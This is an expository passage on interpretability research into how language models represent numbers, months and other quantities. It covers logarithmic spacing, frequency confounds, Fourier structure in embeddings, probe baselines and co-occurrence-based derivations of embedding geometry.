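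The smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is roughly proportional to the quantities themselves, a regularity called Weber's law. For example, telling 100 dots from 120 is about as hard as telling 10 from 12. An internal number line with logarithmic spacing would explain this, since equal ratios are equal distances on such a line.

One theory of why such a line would develop, efficient coding, appeals to frequency. A system that can distinguish only a limited number of levels wastes least if it uses all of them equally often, so it should give more room to common numbers. If the frequency of $n$ is proportional to $n^{-a}$, the simplest version of the theory puts $n$ at position

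$$x(n) \propto \int_1^n t^{-a}\,dt,$$

which is $\ln n$ when $a = 1$.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether language models have this spacing. The developers of Llama 3 and Mistral have not published their training text, so Cacioli used counts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. In 500,000 documents, Cacioli found 6,046,515 integers from 1 to 1,000, whose frequencies fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.773.

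Cacioli then placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in five simple sentences, recorded their hidden states in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and measured the distance between every pair. In all 16 layers of each model's second half, the distances matched differences in the logarithms of the numbers better than differences in the numbers themselves. At Llama's best layers, the rank correlation was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithms and 0.51 to 0.69 for the numbers themselves. The same was true of Qwen2.5 7B, where logarithms also gave the better match. The structure is probably noisier in ordinary text. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes probes that recovered the logarithm of a number almost perfectly from Mistral 7B's hidden states on synthetic data, but accounted for only about half of the variance on numbers in scientific papers.

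Cacioli argues that efficient coding predicts approximately logarithmic spacing for any $a$ from 0.5 to 1.5, but at least in its simplest form the theory predicts less compression than the models have. With $a = 0.773$, the integral places each number $n$ at a position proportional to $n^{0.227}$, so the distance from 100 to 1,000 should be 2.8 times the distance from 1 to 10. On a logarithmic line the two distances are equal. The exponent that best fitted the models was about 0.01, which is almost exactly logarithmic.

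The models' behaviour did not follow their geometry. When asked to compare expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama was right 78.5% of the time and did better when the ratio between the numbers was larger, as Weber's law predicts. Mistral was right 74.8% of the time, but its accuracy depended on the difference between the numbers. When the question used ordinary digits, Llama scored 99.9%, while Mistral scored 50% because it chose by position. Both models also had logarithmic spacing for durations and distances, yet they compared these at chance level, possibly because many questions mixed units and required converting, say, a year into days.

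Cacioli also changed the hidden states, pushing them along the direction that best predicted the logarithm of the number. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was weaker, this affected the model's comparisons about four times as much as pushing in random directions did. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random push. This counts against the idea that the clearest logarithmic spacing exists in order to compare numbers, although the late layers may use size in a way that a push along a single direction cannot reveal. The spacing could instead help the model predict other text, such as the words likely to follow a large number.

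### Large numbers are rare numbers

The main problem for a frequency explanation of the logarithmic line is that size and frequency are nearly the same variable. With an exponent of 0.773, a number ten times larger is

$$10^{0.773} \approx 5.9$$

times rarer. On this curve, 100 is about 35 times rarer than 1, and 1,000 is about 208 times rarer. Taking logarithms of the power law gives $\log f(n) = c - 0.773 \log n$, so for any two numbers $m$ and $n$,

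$$|\log f(m) - \log f(n)| = 0.773\,|\log m - \log n|.$$

If the law held exactly, each difference in log frequency would be 0.773 times the corresponding difference in log size, so any correlation with one set of differences would equal the correlation with the other. A high correlation could then mean that the model orders numbers by size or by how common they are, and testing more numbers, layers or models would not distinguish between these explanations.

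Cacioli's best evidence against a pure frequency explanation is a control with nouns. Cacioli matched each of the 26 numbers with a noun that the model gave a similar probability, then measured the distances between the nouns. The distances followed meaning, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.66, but hardly followed frequency, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.17. So frequency does not automatically arrange words along a line. But nouns differ in meaning in many ways, and these differences could hide an effect of frequency that would be visible among numbers, which differ mainly in size. The control also does not rule out efficient coding, in which frequency only sets the spacing along a line that already represents size. It does not rule out co-occurrence either, because numbers of similar size appear in similar contexts, such as ages or prices.

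Cacioli's follow-up, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), has the same confound. It measures how much a number's hidden state varies between the five sentences. In animals and people, noise grows with the quantity, but in the models this variation shrank slightly as numbers grew. The variation had a rank correlation of about 0.84 with log frequency. Cacioli suggests that common numbers have more variable representations because they occur in more varied contexts. This is reasonable, but the common numbers in the sample are mostly small, so some other property of small numbers could equally be responsible.

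Round numbers can help separate the effects of frequency and size, because they are more common than their size predicts. If 500 were 5.9 times as common as 499 and 501, for example, it would be about as common as a typical number near 50. It should then lie close to such numbers if frequency determines position, but next to 499 if size does. Cacioli's sample is badly suited to this test because, apart from 15, all its numbers above 10 are multiples of ten, so it has no non-round numbers near 500 for comparison.

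For the same reason, we can learn little from the sample about the waves in number representations. A wave of period 10 has the same value at every multiple of ten. Cacioli planned to look for leftover waves only if the logarithmic and related curves fitted badly, and they never did. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) documents regular waves in the number embeddings of many open models, with OLMo 2 32B as an exception. The two findings are compatible because a representation can contain both a logarithmic line for size and waves for the last digit.

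### Breaking the link between size and frequency

The same confound is milder for countries. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of a country's area and its number of mentions in OLMo's corpus. Pairs that break this pattern show whether a model asked for the larger country relies on area or familiarity. For example, Brazil is about 15 times as large as France, but France has three times as many mentions.

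Reversing the question also helps separate the two explanations, because a model that uses size should switch its answer when asked for the smaller country, while one that picks the more familiar name will not. Chan and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on nine comparisons in both directions, including the areas of countries, the birth years of people and the endowments of universities. At the first available checkpoint, frequency explained the model's choices best in 15 of the 18 versions. These included 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller or earlier item, where the more frequent answer is usually wrong. Later in training, the model tended to choose by position in the question, and on many of the tasks it eventually compared the actual values.

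Chan and colleagues then changed the frequencies to test for causation. They trained small models of 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with a small share of sentences that compared countries correctly. In some runs they selected the ordinary text so that all countries had roughly equal numbers of mentions. The early preference for familiar countries became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they also balanced the comparison sentences. The models also learned the correct comparison earlier. This indicates that frequency is a cause of the early preference and not just a correlate, although balancing the mentions also changed the topics. It required choosing different documents, perhaps fewer about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar.

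The frequency of numbers also affects what a network learns about arithmetic. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) compares two ways of choosing the numbers used to train small transformers to find the largest number that divides two others. One draws numbers evenly from 1 to a million, so 90% are above 100,000, and the other draws them evenly on a logarithmic scale. The test questions were the same for both. With numbers written in base 10, models trained on the even draw correctly learned 13 divisors up to 100, while those trained on the logarithmic draw learned 48.

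These two experiments measured answers, not the spacing of representations. For the logarithmic line, the corresponding experiment would train a language model on text in which 900 is as common as 9. With $a = 0$, the efficient-coding formula gives $x(n) \propto n$, so the numbers should be evenly spaced. If the line is instead logarithmic because ratios matter for prediction, it should stay logarithmic. Researchers would have to choose the text carefully, because adding documents with large numbers would also change what those numbers measure and which words follow them.

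## Comparing a pattern with simpler baselines

A baseline is a simpler system that a researcher analyzes in the same way as the model. If the baseline has the same pattern, the pattern alone is not evidence that the model has learned anything beyond what the baseline contains.

A list of how often each number appears in the training corpus can serve as a baseline for the periodic patterns in number embeddings. Fu and colleagues ran the Fourier transform on such a list for the numbers 0 to 999 and found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, have spikes at the same periods, as do those of the older word-embedding methods GloVe and fastText. A list of counts makes no predictions and does no arithmetic, so these spikes cannot show that a model has learned to work with last digits or remainders. On their project page,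 Fu and colleagues call the spikes "a weak diagnostic".

The match does not prove that the model's spikes come from the counts, because two systems can share a pattern for different reasons. Settling the question requires retraining the model on altered text.

### Fourier power and two kinds of scatter

A spike at period 10 suggests that numbers with the same last digit have something in common, and it is tempting to conclude that a probe could sort them by last digit. To see why this doesn't follow, divide the numbers from 0 to $N-1$ into $T$ classes by their remainder after division by $T$. With $T = 10$, one class is 3, 13, 23 and so on. Because a repeating pattern is usually spread over several waves, Fu and colleagues add up the power at periods $T$, $T/2$, $T/3$ and so on:

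$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \lVert F_{\ell/T}\rVert^2.$$

This is the Fourier power for period $T$. Now let $d_r$ be the difference between the average embedding of the numbers with remainder $r$ and the average of all the embeddings, and let $w_n$ be the difference between the embedding of $n$ and the average of its class. The between-class scatter measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average,

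$$S_B = \frac{d_0 d_0^\top + \dots + d_{T-1} d_{T-1}^\top}{T},$$

and the within-class scatter measures how far individual numbers lie from the average of their own class,

$$S_W = \frac{w_0 w_0^\top + \dots + w_{N-1} w_{N-1}^\top}{N}.$$

Both are matrices, because embeddings can spread out more in some directions than in others. The trace, written Tr, adds up the spread over all coordinates. When $T$ divides $N$, Fu and colleagues prove that

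$$\mathrm{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

Averaging over a class cancels every wave that does not repeat every $T$ numbers. Only the waves in $\Phi_T$ remain, so $\Phi_T$ depends entirely on the class averages. The power at all other periods goes into the within-class scatter, and a probe can separate the classes well only if that scatter is small in the directions that distinguish them.

This leads to their theorem that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for separability. If $\Phi_T$ is zero, the class averages are the same and a linear probe can only guess. If $\Phi_T$ is positive, the probe may still fail, because embeddings can have arbitrarily high power and still allow no linear probe to beat guessing by more than a tiny margin.

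The claim that the class averages must differ needs a small qualification, because a linear classifier can sometimes beat chance when they are equal. Suppose three even numbers have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, yet a cut at 0 classifies four of the six correctly. The averages must differ if a flat boundary separates the classes completely, because each class's average lies on the same side of the boundary as its members. They must also differ for logistic regression, the linear probe that Fu and colleagues used, to beat chance on equal-sized classes, because when the averages are equal the fitted probe gives the embeddings zero weight.

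### A worked example with eight numbers

Take the numbers 0 to 7 and period 2, so that the classes are even and odd. Write each number as $n = 2m + r$, where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ numbers the blocks (0, 1), (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7). Give each number a one-dimensional embedding,

$$e(n) = r + Bm,$$

where $B$ sets the distance between blocks.

| $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
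| $e(n)$ with $B = 0.1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| $e(n)$ with $B = 2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

With $B = 0.1$, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.3 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.3, so a cut at 0.65 separates them perfectly. With $B = 2$, even and odd numbers alternate along the line. A linear probe in one dimension can make only one cut, so it can classify at most 5 of the 8 numbers correctly, for example by calling 0 even and everything above it odd.

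The Fourier power is the same in both cases. For period 2, the transform subtracts the sum of the odd numbers' embeddings from the sum of the even ones'. Each odd number sits exactly 1 above its even partner, whatever $B$ is, so the difference is −4 and

$$\Phi_2 = \frac{(-4)^2}{8} = 2.$$

The between-class scatter is $2/8 = 0.25$ in both cases. The within-class scatter is $1.25B^2$, which is 0.0125 when $B = 0.1$ and 5 when $B = 2$. The ratio of between-class to within-class scatter therefore falls from 20 to 0.05.

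An embedding can have power at period 2 without a visible spike there. With $B = 2$, the embedding is the number itself, and a steadily rising line has some power at every period. Its power at the neighbouring period of 2⅔ is 2.3, slightly more than at period 2. With $B = 1.5$, the power at that neighbour drops to 1.3, so period 2 stands out, but even and odd numbers still alternate and the best cut still gets 5 out of 8.

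In the general version of this construction, the best possible accuracy is at most

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{T-1}{N}.$$

For 1,000 numbers and period 10 this is 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Different networks, same text

Real networks behave like both versions of the example. Fu and colleagues trained several networks with roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. One was a transformer. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward, and the LSTM is an older network of that kind. They then trained linear probes to predict each number's remainder, and corrected the accuracy for guessing:

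$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

Guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 1, or 100 when multiplied by 100, as it is here.

| | Spike at period 10 | Probe score for period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | yes | 78 |
| LSTM | yes, larger than the transformer's | about 0 |
| Raw counts | yes | about 0 |

A score of 85 means that the probe correctly identifies the last digit of about 87% of held-out numbers. The raw counts are a harsh comparison for separability because they give the probe only one value per number. The probe also fails on the LSTM's embeddings, which are a fairer comparison because they have 1,024 coordinates, as many as the transformer's.

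Whether a probe works depends on where the periodic signal lies. Fu and colleagues look for the direction with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class scatter. If $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the within-class scatter in the directions where it is largest and smallest, the best ratio satisfies

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N(T-1)\lambda_{\max}} \;\le\; \text{best ratio} \;\le\; \frac{\Phi_T}{N\lambda_{\min}}.$$

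In the LSTM, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 8,569 times $\lambda_{\min}$. For period 10, this makes the upper limit on the ratio about 77,000 times the lower limit, so we can infer almost nothing about the ratio from the power. The LSTM's actual ratio is about a hundredth of the transformer's, because its periodic signal lies in directions where numbers with the same last digit also differ a lot. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles that of the raw counts, and Fu and colleagues suggest that its number embeddings capture little more than frequency.

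The networks also differ in size. The LSTM has 101 million parameters outside its embeddings and the transformer has 189 million. Size probably doesn't explain the gap in their scores, because a 4-layer LSTM did no better or worse than the 12-layer one. Residual connections matter much more. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the embedding can reach later layers without passing through every transformation. Transformers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 all have them. When Fu and colleagues added them to the 12-layer LSTM, its score rose from chance to 85 for period 2 and to 39 for period 10.

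The optimizer also differs in the table above, whose transformer and Gated DeltaNet scores come from training with Muon. Muon is a recent optimizer that evens out the adjustment to each weight matrix across directions. The LSTM trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. With the same optimizer for all, the gap between the LSTM and the others remains:

| Score for period 10 | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
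| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | about 0 |

Neither optimizer is better for every network, and the difference for Mamba-2 is small enough that another random start might reverse it. In the Muon runs, Muon adjusted only the weight matrices in the layers, and AdamW still adjusted the embeddings. The choice of optimizer for the layers can therefore change the geometry of the embeddings. The spikes were nearly identical under both optimizers.

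### Probes trained on shuffled labels

A probe learns from labeled examples, so its success may come partly from its own training. A common check is to shuffle the labels, train the same probe again and test it on held-out examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes probes that sort the hidden states of 13 language models into three classes, according to the evidence available for answering a question. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, almost exactly the one third expected from guessing.

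Beating a shuffled-label baseline shows only that the representations carry some information about the labels, because shuffling removes any connection between an example and its label. That information could be as simple as which words are in the text. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained a probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B to tell which of ten emotions a short description was about. The probe was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% expected from guessing. A classifier that used only weighted word counts, with no language model, reached 54.6%. With 800 test descriptions, the probe's 9-point lead over the word-count classifier is probably not luck, but it is much smaller than its 53.6-point lead over guessing.

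*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a control that compresses each hidden state to 64 random combinations of its coordinates. The compressed states keep some of the original information, so a probe's success on them does not show that its success on the full states is due to chance.

Random labels do not always bring a probe down to chance. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used the same tag each time the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. They compared its accuracy on random and real tags, using representations from the older language model ELMo:

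| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe scores 0.1 points higher on the real task but memorizes far more, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorization and leaves out the part of tagging that depends on context, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same random tag in the control task.

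Memorization cannot explain the scores for single-token numbers, because each number has only one embedding and the held-out numbers were not in the probe's training data. The other periods are a stricter control than random labels. Remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 group the numbers as regularly as last digits do, yet the same kind of probe stayed near chance on them in the 300-million-parameter transformer. The probe therefore needs more than regular classes to succeed.

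### Interpretability tools on untrained networks

Another baseline is a network with random weights. It has learned nothing, but its activations still contain information about its input. The network gives a word the same starting vector every time, and its random layers scramble this vector without erasing the information in it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this baseline into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently significant activity, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. To test a probe, one trains it on the real model and again on $B$ copies with random weights. If $k$ copies do at least as well as the real model, the p-value is

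$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

The paper applies the test to probes that use the hidden states of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the random copies. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. A random network also gives "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, so a probe can learn from the labels which words go with which kind of review.

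One can test what the layers contribute by keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing everything after them. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, a linear probe for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variance using the embeddings alone, and still explained about 38% after random layers. The probe did better with trained layers than with random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. But much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings, before the model had combined any words.

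An untrained network would also be a useful baseline for longer numbers. Fu and colleagues tested numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, by probing the hidden state at the last token. Scores for period 10 were 98 or higher in all seven models. But the last token always contains the last digit, and the same token can end many different numbers, so a probe could memorize which tokens end in which digit. An untrained network might therefore score well too. With single-token numbers, a trained model can easily beat the untrained baseline, because random embeddings contain no information about which numbers share a last digit.

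Sparse autoencoders, the tool used to find the circle of months, have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 components and had Llama 3.1 70B describe when each one is active. Llama then used each description to judge whether marked words in new passages activated the component. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The scores fell to about chance only when every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, which removed even the information about which word it was.

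Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activate a component. In trained networks, components in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they mostly remain specific to one token or a few. A description like "active on the word *March*" is easy to write and check, so components that detect single words can score highly. Heap and colleagues conclude only that the average score cannot show whether the autoencoders find anything more in trained models.

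Researchers can also randomize the sparse autoencoder and leave the network trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values or kept them close to their initial values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72.

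Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. A researcher who used these autoencoders to test whether models represent common things better could get a positive result solely because the autoencoders tend to miss rarer features.

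Agreement between models should also be compared with an untrained baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that randomly initialized language models were more similar to one another than trained models were. The untrained models scored 0.864 and the trained models 0.612, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement of inputs. Similarity can therefore come from a shared architecture. Architecture does not explain the shared frequencies in number embeddings, however, because randomly drawn embeddings have no consistent frequency peaks.

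### What a higher score leaves open

Beating a baseline rules out only the explanation that the baseline represents. The transformer's score of 85 rules out that the counts of single numbers are enough to make last digits separable. It does not show that the digits are separable because the model needs them for arithmetic, since text has other statistics besides these counts. Fu and colleagues also trained PPMI and word2vec, two older methods that learn from co-occurrence alone, on the same 10 billion tokens, and they scored 27.1 and 29.3 for period 10. Co-occurrence can therefore make last digits partly separable even in a method that never has to add. The rest of the transformer's score could come from extracting more from the same co-occurrences, using longer contexts or computing something with the numbers.

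Some structure in large models is harder to explain by a preference for round numbers. GPT-2 scores 99.9 for period 10 and at chance for period 7, while DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.4 for period 7 and 92.0 for period 9. Decimal rounding does not obviously explain periods of seven or nine. But the two models differ in training data as well as size, and some multiples of seven appear in text for reasons unrelated to rounding, such as 14 and 28 days.

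A model can use a structure even when a simpler baseline shows the same one. The raw counts have the same spikes as GPT-2 XL, but Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL used its waves for addition after further training. A probe can also read a structure that the model doesn't use. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a probe could read waves of period 10 late in every model, but rotating them changed each model's answer on at most 6 of 180 prompts, and never to the number that the rotation should have produced.

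## Calculating the geometry that word co-occurrence predicts

A structure that also appears in word2vec can come from co-occurrence alone. A more demanding test of a frequency explanation is to calculate the shape the embeddings should have from the co-occurrence counts before comparing it with a model's. Karkada and colleagues did this for months, historical years and US states.

### From counts to coordinates

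The calculation starts with a table that has a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary. The entry for words $i$ and $j$ is

$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

where $P_i$ is again the unigram probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability of finding both words in the same window of text. The entry is zero if the two words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. Near zero it is almost the same as pointwise mutual information, but it always stays between −2 and 2. A pair that occurs together at 1.22 times the chance rate gets 0.20 on both measures, while a pair at fifty times the chance rate gets 3.9 for mutual information and 1.92 in the table.

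The division removes the effect of how common each word is, as in mutual information, so this explanation relies on co-occurrence rather than unigram frequency.

In 2025, Karkada and other colleagues had shown that word2vec does approximately the following. It looks for vectors whose dot products match the table, by making

$$\sum_{i,j} \left(w_i \cdot w_j - M^{\star}_{ij}\right)^2$$

as small as possible. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are words, so they cannot match every entry. The best compromise uses the table's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that the table only stretches: multiplying the table by the list gives the same list times a constant, which is the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embeddings. If $\phi(i)$ is its value for word $i$ and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, the coordinate is

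$$\sqrt{\lambda}\,\phi(i).$$

The largest eigenvalues therefore give the directions in which the embeddings spread out most. Real tables also have many negative eigenvalues, which the simplest version of the theory ignores. Karkada and colleagues think this is why their predictions match the relative sizes of the coordinates but usually not their absolute scale.

### Four seasons

Suppose that the only words are the names of the seasons and that the table is:

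| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Winter** | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Spring** | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| **Summer** | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **Autumn** | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Neighbouring seasons occur together about 22% more often than chance, and opposite seasons a third less often. Four patterns pass through this table unchanged except for their size:

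| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1.0 + 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1.0 + 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each pattern, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate for every season. The two patterns with eigenvalue 1.4 put winter at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order.

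The pattern of four ones adds 0.5 to every season, which shifts them all equally without changing their arrangement. The alternating pattern raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. The months form a similar saddle, which researchers call a Pringle, after the crisp. The dot product of winter and spring over all four coordinates is 0.25 + 0 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.2, which matches the table.

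The shape is a circle because the eigenvalue 1.4 occurs twice, so both coordinates have the same scale. If spring and autumn occurred together as often as expected by chance, while the value for winter and summer stayed at −0.4, the two eigenvalues would be 1.4 and 1.0 and the circle would become an ellipse.

### Why the coordinates are sines and cosines

Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are. For example, January and February should occur together about as often as November and December. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting every month by the same amount leaves the associations unchanged.

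Let $C(d)$ be the entry for months that are $d$ months apart, and try the pattern $\cos(km)$, where $m$ is the number of the month and $k$ is chosen so that the wave fits a whole number of times into the year. Multiplying it by the table gives, for month $m$,

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos(k(m+d)) = \left[\sum_d C(d)\cos(kd)\right]\cos(km).$$

Expanding $\cos(k(m+d))$ also produces sine terms, but they cancel because three months ahead counts the same as three months back. The result is the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. A sine wave of the same frequency gives the same constant. The waves therefore come in pairs with equal eigenvalues, except for the constant pattern and the one that alternates from month to month. Each pair with a positive eigenvalue gives a circle.

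The function $C$ determines which circle is largest. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. For closely spaced points with such a decline, the theory gives a wave the amplitude

$$a_k = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is larger if the association fades more slowly. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes. The wave that repeats once a year gives the circle of months, and the one that repeats twice a year bends it.

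Historical years do not wrap around, so their waves need not complete a whole number of cycles and the curve stays open. Plotting any two of the curve's coordinates against each other should produce looping figures called Lissajous curves. Karkada and colleagues found these in embeddings made from Wikipedia. This is better evidence for the theory than the month circle, which researchers already knew about. The theory also implies that a linear probe can recover the year from a few slow waves, with a squared error roughly inversely proportional to the number of waves.

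If the association between two integers simply faded with the distance between them, shorter waves would be steadily weaker and there would be no spike at period 10. A spike would appear if, in addition, numbers ten apart occurred in similar contexts whatever their last digit, so that 43 went with 53 just as 40 goes with 50. This would preserve the symmetry. A spike would also appear if only round numbers shared contexts, but this would break the symmetry, because 40 would then behave differently from 43.

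Fu and colleagues' result for word2vec suggests that text carries information about a number's last digit beyond whether the number is round. The probe scored 29.3 for period 10, which means it got about 36% of last digits right. A probe that recognized every number ending in 0 or 5 and guessed among the other eight digits would get 30%.

### How closely the predictions match

Karkada and colleagues counted word co-occurrences in 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They computed the word embeddings from the eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table instead of training them. The close match between these embeddings and the predicted curves is therefore mainly evidence that the counts are nearly symmetric. Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, is a harder test because it is a deep transformer that learned by predicting the next token. Its hidden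 states for prompts such as "The month of the year is January" form the predicted circle, and its hidden states for prompts about years form the predicted open curve.

Two deviations can be explained. The Wikipedia curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles cover the wars that those years have different co-occurrence patterns from nearby years. In Gemma, the representations of years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, are unusually similar because the tokenizer splits years into digits, not because of how whole years co-occur.

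The match for the 48 contiguous US states is looser. States are not evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues computed the eigenvectors numerically, assuming that association falls with geographic distance. They chose the two parameters of this decline by eye and compared the resulting maps by eye. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the country in the theory, in the word embeddings and in two neural models. For Gemma, they left out the strongest pattern because it mostly separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

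Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how well the prediction fits the month circle. They used a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens and separated "May" the month from "may" the verb. Replacing the entry for each pair of months with the average for pairs equally far apart preserved 87% of the variation, so the symmetry is good but not perfect. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. Successive months were typically 31 degrees apart on the main circle, close to the theoretical 30.

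The same mathematics works outside ordinary language. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two chords occur close together stays roughly the same if both move up or down by the same interval. Storan and colleagues used this symmetry to derive the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement of chords in music theory. The derived positions matched those in chord embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

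### Deleting the months' shared occurrences

To test whether the month circle comes from the months' co-occurrences with each other, Karkada and colleagues replaced $P_{ij}$ with its chance value $P_i P_j$ for every pair of months, which sets the pair's entry in the table to zero. They edited only the table, so sentences that mention two months stayed in the corpus and still counted towards each month's association with other words.

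In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still lay around a circle in calendar order (again leaving out May), and their dot products closely matched the entries that Karkada and colleagues had deleted.

Other words explain how. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so the months' associations with such words still reveal the order of the calendar. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, meaning a quantity that affects the text without appearing in the counts. Here it is the time of year, $t$. If word $i$ is most common at time $t_i$, its probability at time $t$ is

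$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,[1 + g(t - t_i)],$$

where $g$ is a bump that averages to zero over the year. If nothing but the season links two words, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)],$$

where $K$ measures how far the two words' seasons overlap. Suppose that each word is 50% more common than usual at its peak and 50% less common six months later, and follows a cosine in between. Two words with the same peak then occur together 12.5% more often than chance, and two words with opposite peaks 12.5% less often. Words whose peaks are three months apart occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. The association depends only on the difference in season, so translation symmetry no longer needs to be an assumption.

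All seasonal words contribute to the same yearly wave, and its eigenvalue grows in proportion to their number. Only 144 of the table's 625 million entries are for pairs of months, so setting them to zero barely changes the wave. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions keeps the strongest patterns and represents those zeros poorly. One with many more dimensions could represent them accurately, so the circle's survival depends on compression as well as on the seasonal words.

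A smaller test supports this explanation. Karkada and colleagues made a table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the entries between months still at zero. The embeddings recovered the order of the months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, the order was lost. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

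The frequency explanation is therefore about a seasonal pattern throughout the vocabulary, and the pairs of months are a small part of that pattern. Filtering every sentence that names two months from the training data would probably not remove the circle from a language model.

### A circle from compressed lists of words

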